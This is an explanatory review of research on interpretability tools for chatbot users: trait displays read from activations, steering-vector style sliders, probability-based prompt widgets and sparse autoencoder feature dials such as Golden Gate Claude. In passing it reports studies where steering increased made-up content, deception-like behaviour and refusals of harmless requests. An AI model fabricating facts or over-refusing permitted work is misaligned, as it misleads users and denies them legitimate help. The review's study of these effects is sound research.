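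The sunburst did not change what people did. Those who saw it tried an average of 1.64 prompts, compared with 1.58 for the others, and the two groups ended up with similar chatbots. People who saw the sunburst were also no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour, but they rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and wanted to use it again.

They also reported more trust in their chatbot, 5.60 versus 5.13. Karny and colleagues attribute this to the display, but the evidence is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant, in one of several comparisons, and trust did not rise significantly more in one group than in the other over the session. More trust is also not clearly an improvement when people have learned nothing that helps them predict the chatbot. Less trust would have been appropriate for one participant, who asked for honesty, saw that the display gave it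 little weight, and then received false information.

The gauge tracked some traits better than others. The researchers tested it with prompts that asked for a trait at levels from one to five, then checked how closely the scores followed. For five of the eight traits, the requested level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in the scores. It explained just over half for sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination (the invention of false information), two of the traits that users most need a warning about.

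### Does agreeing with the gauge mean being right?

A chatbot's manner can drift over a long conversation, and a prediction made at the start can't show this. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) therefore made a version that updates after every message. It shows six pairs of traits, plots how one of them has changed, and highlights the message that caused the latest large change. They also replaced the original model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because small models had behaved too inconsistently in conversation to analyze reliably. This casts some doubt on the 2025 results, which came from the smaller model.

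The new study had 246 participants. Each held two ten-minute conversations, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bold character willing to play any role. Nobody had a display in the first conversation. In the second, 81 people still had none, 85 saw a fixed sunburst based on the system prompt, and 80 saw the updating version. After each conversation they rated the six traits, and the researchers compared these ratings with the model's scores:

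error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

Both ratings and scores run from −1 to 1, so the average error of roughly 0.6 that people started with is almost a third of the scale. Talking to the chatbot without a display didn't make them more accurate. Measured against the scores at the start of the conversation, their average error rose from 0.57 before chatting to 0.63 afterwards for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-player.

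The displays reduced the error in the second conversation by about a third of a standard deviation compared with no display. The updating version beat the fixed one by a similar amount on the main measure, the average score over the conversation, but not on the first or last score. The benefit was concentrated in the role-playing chatbot, which was harder to judge. People without a display also became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, while those with one did not. That difference is useful if it holds up, but the rise in confidence was only just significant.

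The study used the gauge's own scores as the correct answers, so people who saw those scores during the conversation naturally gave ratings closer to them. Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not just copy an answer, because they had to combine many readings into one judgement. But someone who saw the empathy wedge stay short for ten minutes could give empathy a low rating without much insight.

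Two participants show why this matters. One saw the fixed display, which indicated slight empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The scores computed in the background had fallen well below zero after a change of topic, so this person's judgment from the replies matched the scores. The other saw the updating display but ignored it, and judged the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" from its replies. The empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the researchers count this rating as a large error.

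The gauge may have picked up a coldness that wasn't apparent in the replies, or it may have been wrong and the replies were kind. The validation can't settle this because it tested how the scores related to instructions. The scores closely followed the levels requested in artificial system prompts, with at least 90% of the variation explained for every trait, and people agreed fairly well about what levels those prompts asked for. But this participant was judging replies in an open conversation about making friends and finding work as a narrator.

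The researchers also simulated conversations with messages designed to bring out each trait. Messages meant to elicit empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66, but messages meant to elicit sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the assistant resisted being sycophantic or the gauge barely registered it, and a user would have trouble telling which from the display.

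TalkTuner has an advantage here, because its users can compare the gauge with facts about themselves. Neural Transparency uses newer models but reads different things from them, so its results don't show whether TalkTuner's probes and pins would work as well on those models. Both tools need access to activations, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have unless the company provides it. For traits such as empathy, a fairer test would have people outside the study judge the replies without seeing any scores, then check whether the display brought users closer to those judgements.

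## Style sliders for language models compared with prompting

A style slider steers a language model's activations to change how it writes, for example by making its text more formal or more vivid. TalkTuner's users can tell when the dashboard gets their age wrong, but writers are often less sure what they want. They may feel that a draft is off without being able to say why, and recognise the right tone only when they see it. Sliders could let them adjust the tone without having to describe it, provided that each slider changes the quality it is labelled with.

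### Building a steering vector from contrasts

Most style sliders use vectors built like the formality vector in the first section, by subtracting one average activation from another. The researchers behind *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* did this for six emotions, using about 54,000 Reddit comments that already had emotion labels. Because each emotion has several others to contrast with, the vector for a target emotion t at one layer is

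v = ā(t) − (ā(c₁) + ā(c₂) + ... + ā(cₛ)) / s

Here ā is an average activation, and c₁ to cₛ are the s contrasting categories. Suppose the averages are (5, 2) for joy, (1, 4) for anger and (3, 0) for sadness. Anger and sadness average (2, 2), so the vector for joy is (5, 2) − (2, 2) = (3, 0). The second number is 0 because joy has the same value there as the average of the other two emotions.

Whatever all the comments share, such as Reddit slang, cancels out in the same way, but anything that happens to accompany joy stays in the vector. If the joyful comments were mostly about pets, the joy slider would also push the model towards writing about pets.

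One way to avoid this is to keep the topics the same on both sides. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, wrote five prompts that call for a behaviour and five that call for its opposite or for neutral replies. They paired each prompt with 20 questions and subtracted the average activations of one side from those of the other. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 examples for each side. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the two sides and used its weights as the steering direction, much as TalkTuner does.

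With all these methods, somebody has to decide in advance which style the slider will control.

### Finding sliders in the model's own drafts

*DimSteer* presents a writing tool that proposes its own sliders for each prompt. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, first writes 30 drafts, choosing words with some randomness. For each draft, the software averages the layer 21 activations over the generated text, which makes each draft one point in activation space. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. DimSteer keeps the first three directions.

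If four drafts have activations of (1, 3), (5, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 4), their average is (3, 3), and subtracting it leaves (−2, 0), (2, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The squared distances from the average add up to 10. The horizontal direction accounts for 8 of that and the vertical direction for 2, so the first slider would represent 80% of the variation and the second 20%. The interface shows the writer how prominent each direction is, which doesn't necessarily indicate how useful it is.

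PCA doesn't name the directions it finds or show which end is "more" of a quality. DimSteer therefore shows a second model, Llama 3 8B, drafts from both ends of a direction and prompts it for a one- or two-word label. If the label describes the negative end, the software flips the direction. For a description of a thunderstorm, this produced sliders called Vividness, Sensory and Dissonance. If two labels share four consecutive letters, the software drops the less prominent slider. This test can't detect synonyms, so the software kept both Vivid and Sensational for a description of a night market.

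When the writer moves the sliders, the software changes the layer-21 activation h for each new piece of text:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + ...)

Each v is a direction of length 1, each α is a slider's position, between −1.5 and 1.5, and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a slider at 0.2 with the direction (1, 0) adds (1, 0). If h is (30, 40), the same setting adds (10, 0). The slider's position therefore gives the strength as a multiple of the activation's length, while the raw vectors in the first section had no clear unit of strength.

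At a slider's limit of 1.5, the software adds a vector one and a half times as long as the original activation. The researchers chose this limit after trying strengths up to 3 and checking whether the text stayed fluent and on task. But the limit applies to each slider separately, so several sliders together can exceed it. Because the PCA directions are at right angles, three sliders at their limits add a vector 1.5 × √3, or about 2.6, times as long as the activation.

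In an earlier test by the same researchers, eight people listed the style sliders they would want for 20 prompts. About 73% of the top two directions for each prompt matched something people had asked for. These directions covered 44% of the requests, while the most that two sliders per prompt could have covered was roughly 52%. DimSteer's users can also type the name of a missing style, and the software builds a vector for it from contrasting examples.

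### Sixteen writers try both

In the main study, 16 people revised drafts both with sliders and by typing instructions, using the same model for both. Half started with sliders and half with typed instructions. They worked on four assigned pieces, such as an urgent message about a crashed system, and one piece closer to their own needs. They stopped when they were satisfied.

| | Prompting | Sliders |
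|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, out of 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |
| Mean time per task | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Revisions per task (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All 16 participants found the sliders less mentally demanding than prompting, but only 11 preferred them overall, which could easily be chance with so few people. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompting, and they split evenly on which they would use for their own writing.

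The researchers told participants in the slider condition to rely on the sliders, although the full tool also accepts typed instructions. This isolated the effect of the sliders, but it probably made people feel less in control. It may also explain some of the time saved, since people with only three sliders soon run out of things to try and may stop earlier than people who can type any request. Nobody outside the study judged the finished texts, so the equal success ratings show only that participants were about equally satisfied with their own.

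A slider change took 14.9 seconds on average, far from the immediate response that Shneiderman wanted. People made four or five changes per task, so they spent about a third of their time waiting.

Participants mostly agreed that the labels described what the sliders did. But when asked whether the sliders changed *only* what the labels said, they gave a median rating of 4.5, which was not reliably above the neutral midpoint of 4. Thirteen of the 16 participants checked the changes in a view that marks added and deleted text, and nine kept it open throughout.

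All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for those changes. One participant wanted the storm to feel more uncomfortable but "couldn't think of how to describe it", and liked the Dissonance slider.

This benefit may come from the suggestions, which an ordinary chatbot can also make, rather than from the steering. In a small side test, eight other people compared DimSteer's labels with ones that GPT-5.6 Luna had proposed for the same four prompts. They found 81% of DimSteer's labels and 84% of the chatbot's useful. They rated 29% of DimSteer's labels as both useful and something they would not have thought of themselves, compared with 17% of the chatbot's. However, they saw only the labels and did not use the sliders. A better test would give people who type prompts the same list of suggestions and measure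 how much of the advantage remains.

### A slider, an eye test or a guess

People may know what they want but not which slider value will produce it. Bo and colleagues compared three ways of setting the steering strength in a chatbot that gave everyday advice. Fourteen people asked for help with a gift, a holiday in Paris, a restaurant and recipes, using a different interface for each task. Each task had one scale from −100 to 100, such as budget to luxury for gifts. These scales change what the chatbot recommends as well as how it writes.

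The first interface was a plain slider. The second calibrated the strength before the conversation by showing two answers, one steered at −100 and the other at 100, and asking which the person preferred. The software then moved the rejected setting towards the preferred one. If someone slightly prefers the luxury answer, the lower setting rises from −100 to 0. If they then slightly prefer the cheaper answer, the upper setting falls from 100 to 50, and the final strength is 25, the average of 0 and 50. One participant compared this to an eye test.

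The third interface had no control at all. It adjusted the strength after each message:

new strength = old strength + p(dissatisfaction × direction)

The direction is positive if the message is closer in meaning to a phrase such as "I want more luxury" and negative if it is closer to "I want lower cost", and p converts the product into a step on the scale. To measure dissatisfaction, a classifier estimates the probability that the message is negative in tone and the probability that it is neutral, and the software adds 0.75 times the first to 0.25 times the second. A message that is 60% likely to be negative and 20% likely to be neutral scores 0.5.

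This rule is flawed because even a neutral message scores 0.25 and the software always picks a direction. A harmless question about the second item on a list would therefore change the recommendations.

Participants rated their own preferences before the tasks, so the researchers could compare the settings and the replies with those ratings. In the table, "right side" means the strength was on the same side of zero as the person's stated preference. The last column measures how closely the replies followed those preferences, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

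| Interface | Strength on the right side | Average error | Replies and preferences (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 86% | 27.8 | 0.46 |
| Calibration | 86% | 41.4 | 0.59 |
| Learning from messages | 57% | 50.1 | 0.14 |
| Prompting only | none set | none set | 0.03 |

Two of the 14 people set the slider to the wrong side, as judged by their earlier ratings. Those ratings are an imperfect standard because many participants changed their minds during a task. Calibration could also go wrong. It put one man at −75, firmly on the budget side, but he then asked the chatbot for diamond studs and designer brands.

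Prompting did badly in the last column, but the comparison isn't quite fair because everyone used the prompting interface first, while they were still getting used to the chatbot and the tasks.

Participants also rated the slider about the same as prompting for satisfaction, control and willingness to use it again. Of the three steerable interfaces, only calibration scored significantly higher than prompting for satisfaction. Bo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants preferred some kind of steerable chatbot, because each person's favourite of the three scored higher than prompting. This comparison is biased towards steering, since the highest of three ratings would usually beat a single one even if all four interfaces were equally good.

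Six people preferred the slider, five preferred the interface that learned from messages, and three preferred calibration. The learning interface was the least accurate of the three, but it let people simply talk, and one person described it as "more seamless".

### Sliders that change word probabilities

Malleable Prompting lets people turn words in their own prompts into controls, without needing vectors. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for a funny blog post in three paragraphs, where "funny" can become a slider and "3 paragraphs" a counter with plus and minus buttons. Counters and drop-down menus only replace the words in the prompt. Sliders and on/off switches change the model's next-token probabilities without changing its activations.

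For every possible next token x, the software compares the model's prediction with and without the word "funny" in the prompt:

F(x) = log p(x with "funny") − log p(x without "funny")

It then sets the new probability according to the slider's position λ:

log p′(x) = log p(x without "funny") + λF(x)

At 0, the word has no effect, and at 1 the model behaves as it would with the ordinary prompt. The slider goes up to 3. Suppose "glitter" has a probability of 2% without "funny" and 4% with it, so "funny" doubles its probability. At a setting of 3, the software doubles the original 2% three times, to 16%. At 0.5, it multiplies the 2% by √2, which gives 2.8%. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

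This method can turn any phrase into a slider without a set of examples, but each active slider requires an extra prediction at every token. A slider for "funny" can only apply more or less of whatever the model associates with that word.

The software tracks how much each slider changed each token's probability, so it can show where a slider took effect. Clicking "funny" marks in green the words that slider made more likely and in red the words it made less likely. When the researchers moved a slider, the probabilities of the marked words changed in the predicted direction 81% of the time, compared with 67% for unmarked words. DimSteer's comparison view shows what changed but not which slider caused the change.

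Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their sliders change the text in even steps, which the prompt-based complexity slider in the first section failed to do. They compared their method with written instructions such as "formality: 2/7" and had GPT-5 mini rate the results on a seven-point scale. Each step should ideally raise the rating by one point, but it rose by 0.61 with their method and 0.32 with written instructions. GPT-5 mini's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is wide.

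In the user study, 12 people tried to reproduce a given text as closely as possible, then revised the result to match a second version and a third. They did this once with the widgets and once with ordinary prompting, using Qwen3-8B both times. Two raters checked each text against four requirements, such as the right tone or format. The texts met an average of 3.61 requirements with the widgets and 3.31 with prompting.

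This is better evidence than participants' own sense of success, but the gain is small and may not come from the sliders. The tool also suggested preferences, kept a map of earlier versions and highlighted the effects of each control, while the comparison interface was a plain chat. The target texts also differed in tone, audience and format, the same qualities the widgets adjust.

Zhang's participants rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with the widgets and 4.08 without them. DimSteer's users were divided on whether they felt in control. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhang's participants could still edit the prompt directly, and five of the 12 did so when no widget offered what they wanted.

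### How far a slider can go

Someone who drags a slider to its end expects the strongest version of the style. In practice they may get nonsense. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* reports how 190 people rated texts that researchers had steered towards six emotions at eight strengths, counting zero. Each person read 48 texts written for the same prompt and rated the intensity of every emotion and how comprehensible the text was, both from 0 to 7. These are the average ratings for texts steered towards disgust:

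| Strength | Disgust | Anger | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 5.83 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 1.51 | 5.87 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 1.81 | 5.70 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 2.32 | 4.97 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 2.97 | 4.66 |
| 0.30 | 4.60 | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.50 | 2.77 |

The strengths are much smaller than DimSteer's partly because the researchers added the vectors at every layer. They recommend a strength of about 0.15, where the text is still as clear as before but disgust is only 1.98 out of 7. Most of the increase in disgust comes between 0.15 and 0.25, where the text also gets harder to follow. Beyond 0.25, readers notice little extra disgust, and the text becomes much less clear.

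Fear behaved much like disgust but stayed clearer. Joy peaked at 0.30 and then fell. Surprise didn't increase at all, so a large set of examples evidently doesn't guarantee a working slider. The researchers had 5,839 comments to build the surprise vector from and only 814 for fear.

Steering towards disgust also made the texts seem angrier to readers. An automatic emotion classifier mostly missed such side effects, so a developer who relied on it would think the slider more precise than readers find it.

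In the researchers' own examples, changing the style also changed the facts, although they describe style as a filter that affects only the phrasing. Asked to describe a typical family's day in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about bacon for breakfast and board games in the evening. When it was steered moderately towards anger, the children wore the same clothes every day because their parents couldn't afford new ones, and the mother did the laundry by hand. This is harmless in fiction, but in a report, poverty made up because of an anger slider would be as bad as TalkTuner's missing flights to Hawaii.

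Bas and Novak found a similar limit across 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of famous scientists. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. As the strength increased, the behaviour became more pronounced, peaked and then faded, a pattern known as an inverted U. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. The behaviour probably fades because the text becomes too garbled to express it.

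For most behaviours, the effect of steering peaks below the maximum strength. A designer has to end the slider before that peak, which varies by behaviour. Bas and Novak tested whether steering worked better when the positive and negative examples were further apart, and found no relation (a correlation of −0.045), so each slider needs its own tests. For the vegan persona they illustrate, collecting more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

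### When a slider beats a sentence

Sliders work best for changes of degree. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, a participant using ordinary prompts asked for a shorter text, hoping to halve it, and got one a fifth as long. The participant could only try to correct the length by adding adverbs to the prompt. A slider would have offered a halfway setting, but the participant would first have had to learn what that setting meant. For some complex qualities, such as "professional", another participant had to try the maximum first to find the limit.

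Prompting works best when the request is simple or specific. Eight of the 12 participants in that study preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, where setting up controls is more work than typing a line. Users also need prompts to specify facts, structure and exceptions, because a style slider can't express instructions such as "move the third paragraph to the top" or "leave out the client's name".

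The kind of behaviour matters too. Bas and Novak compared steering with a prompt that simply told the same model what to be. The scores, out of 100, show how strongly the replies expressed the behaviour:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Undesirable behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
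| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply knowledge. This is plausible for Marie Curie, because a steering vector adds the same push whatever the question, while a good impersonation needs different facts for each answer. A prompt with her name lets the model retrieve those facts. The rest of the ranking is less certain. Public figures also come last in another part of the same paper, but there stock characters reach higher peaks than personality traits do.

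Steering also reduced relevance more than the first two rows suggest. Averaged over all behaviours, relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. The steering average seems to include strengths far past the peak, which a well-designed slider would exclude, so the loss at a good setting should be smaller.

Steering affected some undesirable behaviours more than the averages show. It raised the tendency to make things up by over 60 points more than prompting did. A tool like DimSteer, which lets anyone create a slider for any trait, could therefore make a model less truthful than a typed request would.

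All these comparisons used small models, with four to nine billion parameters. Larger models generally follow instructions more closely, which could narrow the gap in effort. They may also respond better to requests for small changes, such as "slightly warmer". Both kinds of slider, like TalkTuner, need access to the model's internal numbers, which most commercial chatbots don't give their users.

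Many of DimSteer's participants wanted sliders and prompts together, and this seems the most sensible design. A writer could ask for the content in a prompt and then adjust the tone with a slider. But the model must still respond to the prompt while it is being steered. Bo and colleagues steered five models along the budget–luxury scale and added a sentence to the prompt about the user's budget or taste for luxury. The sentence made a significant difference in only one model, Gemma 2 9B, which they chose for their user study partly for this reason. With the other four, a user who left the slider on "budget" and typed that they wanted to splurge might have seen little change.

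## Golden Gate Claude and feature dials

A feature dial strengthens or weakens one concept inside a language model, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Building a style slider requires contrasting examples or a batch of drafts. A sparse autoencoder instead produces millions of directions in one training run, without anyone first choosing which concepts to control. Users then have to find the right dial and hope that its label is accurate.

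### From activations to a labelled dial

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot model it had released that March. The researchers used activations from the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a value:

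fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the list of activations, eᵢ is the feature's list of encoder weights and bᵢ is a constant. This is the same weighted sum that a linear probe computes, except that a negative result becomes 0 and the feature stays inactive. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those values:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to a feature, and c is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts both halves to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

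loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + ...)

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets how strongly. Without the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ in the second term, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to match.

Suppose the activations are (4, 3), λ is 0.4, c is zero and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The first two features, at values of 4 and 3, reproduce the activations exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The third feature alone, at 4.8, gives (3.84, 2.88). Its squared error is 0.04 and its penalty is 1.92, for a loss of 1.96. Training therefore favours the single feature, even though it reproduces the activations slightly less accurately.

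An encoder that has learned this might give the third feature weights of (0.8, 0.6) and a constant of −0.2, which produces 3.2 + 1.8 − 0.2 = 4.8. If the first feature has weights of (1, −1) and a constant of −2, its sum is −1, which becomes 0. If the second feature has weights of (−1, 1) and no constant, its sum is also −1, so it stays inactive too.

Anthropic's three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one token, and the activations reconstructed from these features captured at least 65% of the variation in the original activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were.

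Features are numbered but unlabeled after training. To label one, a researcher or another language model looks at the texts that activate it most. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary was most active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge and to Wikipedia's opening sentence about it in several languages. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 examples fitted the label. The strongest activations all fitted well, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist sights. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a feature responds every time its concept appears. They also chose their main examples because they were easy to interpret, so a typical feature's label is probably less reliable.

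Turning the dial replaces the feature's value with one the user chooses. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) sets out the steps of Anthropic's method. The software first records the difference between the original activations and the copy, which is (0.16, 0.12) in the example. If the user sets the third feature to 10, the decoder produces (8, 6). Adding the difference back gives (8.16, 6.12), and the model continues from there. This equals adding 5.2 times the feature's direction to the original activations, so the method is ordinary steering with a strength that the software calculates for each token.

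### A bridge in every answer

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. Visitors to the Claude website could reach it by clicking a small bridge logo. In the research paper, Templeton and colleagues had set the feature to ten times its highest recorded value, and the model had identified itself as the bridge.

According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would answer a question about how to spend $10 by recommending a drive across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a piece also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Willison (2024) asked the model for pet pelican names, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

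This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes. The researchers had labelled it by looking only at where it was active, yet turning it up in unrelated conversations had the effect the label suggests. The result is much weaker evidence of precise control. Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, and the software did target a single feature out of millions. But the bridge also appeared in answers where it wasn't wanted, such as the one about how to spend $10. Useful control would add the bridge only to the answers where the user wants it.

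It's also impossible to tell from the jokes about the bridge whether the model had become worse at arithmetic or more likely to make things up. A user could probably get much the same character by prompting an ordinary chatbot to play a bridge, so the demonstration doesn't show that the dial can do more than a prompt.

Templeton and colleagues tested another feature more thoroughly. It was active on mistakes in code, including a misspelled variable name and division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. With the feature at three times its maximum, the model made up an error message for code that worked. With the feature at minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug.

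In that experiment, turning down the feature made the model overlook the bug, although a programmer might expect turning down a dial labelled "code errors" to reduce bugs. The model did rewrite the code correctly in one version of the test, but Templeton and colleagues warn that this depended on details of the prompt. Turning the feature down also meant giving it a negative value, which is unnatural because the encoder never produces values below 0.

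### Twenty-nine dials for social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports measurements of steering's effects, which the Golden Gate Claude demonstration lacked. The researchers selected 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. They tested the model on general knowledge (MMLU) and medical research (PubMedQA) to see whether steering damaged its abilities. They measured nine kinds of social bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, and also asked the model to choose between positions on abortion and immigration.

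The researchers tried strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, exam scores changed little. Outside that range they fell steeply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The same range worked for all 29 features, which would help a designer who wants to put one limit on every dial. Bas and Novak found that the best strength for style sliders varied by behaviour, so the same range may not work for features unrelated to bias.

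Staying within the range did not prevent side effects. Turning a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" up from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, although users might expect from the label that it would fall. It also raised the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic suggests that the model may have put too much emphasis on gender in its answers. The labels came from an automatic process that identifies the topic of the texts where a feature is active, so users can't tell from a label whether turning the dial up will produce more bias or more objections to it.

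The political features had similar problems. Turning up "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature specifically about immigration increased those by only 3.9%. A feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 24%. People who turn up "neutrality" may not expect more opposition to immigration, even if the feature pushes answers towards the middle.

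The best results came from two features labelled "Neutrality and Impartiality" and "Multiple perspectives and balance". Turning up either one tended to lower all nine bias scores. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature reduced the overall score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy, possibly because it made the model more likely to answer that it can't tell, which BBQ allows. That would lower every bias score but also cause mistakes on questions that do have an answer.

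These effects are modest, and the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, so small differences could be noise. They also picked just 29 features out of millions. In preliminary tests, prompts had about the same mix of intended and unintended effects on the abortion and immigration questions as the dials did.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reported side effects in a different model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Using features to make the model safer led it to refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model refused none of the questions on those tests, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

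### How dials compare with asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared feature steering with prompting, fine-tuning and simpler steering vectors on a much larger set of concepts. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, the model had to follow ten ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers.

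A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent answer that is full of references to the Golden Gate Bridge but only partly follows the instruction would get 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. An answer that ignores the instruction altogether gets 0, however often it mentions the bridge. For the steering methods, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths and reported the scores on the other half.

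The table averages the results over the two layers of each model. The last column shows how well each method recognises a concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Recognising the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
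| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Feature chosen for recognition | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The researchers' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction per concept, training it to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time. Many style sliders use a simple method, the difference between averages.

Prompting beat feature steering by a wide margin, and the gap was wider in the larger model because prompting scores rose by half while feature steering scores barely changed. Both models are small and old by now. If the trend continues, the gap will be larger in current chatbots, though none of these studies tested that.

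The last two rows again show that a method can detect a concept well but steer it poorly. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best recognised each concept, recognition improved from 0.70 to 0.92, but steering got slightly worse. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than any other method in the table. Probe directions worked much better in TalkTuner, but it needed them for only four attributes and added them at ten layers instead of one.

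The comparison is somewhat unfair to feature steering. If a label is wrong, prompting still follows the label, while steering does whatever the feature actually does and gets a low score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the result. The automatic labels tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Poor labels are a serious objection for researchers who want to know how much information a sparse autoencoder has captured, but they matter less to someone choosing a dial, who usually has only the label to judge it by.

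### Better features or easier concepts?

Several researchers have since tried to improve the results by choosing features more carefully. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. One feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary". When they turned it up far enough to have any effect, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature for hair in a later layer hardly responded to the word "hair", but when they turned it up to the right strength, the model continued "She saw" with a sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

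To find output features, the researchers list the 20 words that a feature's direction most favours. They then give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," with the feature turned up. For whichever of the 20 words now ranks highest among the possible next words, they calculate

(1 − r / V) × p

where p is the word's probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this quantity compared with the model without steering. A word near the top of the ranking with a probability of 80% gives a score of about 0.8 if it was very unlikely before. The hair feature scored 0.81, and the "primary" feature scored almost nothing. Testing a feature takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept.

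Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

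Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. But their scores were already well above AxBench's before they selected any features, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the automatic grader is unstable. Compared with their own repeat without selection, selecting features raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, so most of the gain over AxBench at layer 31 came from something else.

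Selection also removes features, along with their concepts. In a separate experiment, even a threshold of 0.01 discarded about 60% of the features. The average improves partly because the hard cases are gone, while the prompting score still covers all the concepts. A tool could use the output score to hide dials that don't work, but someone who wanted one of the hidden concepts would have to type a request instead.

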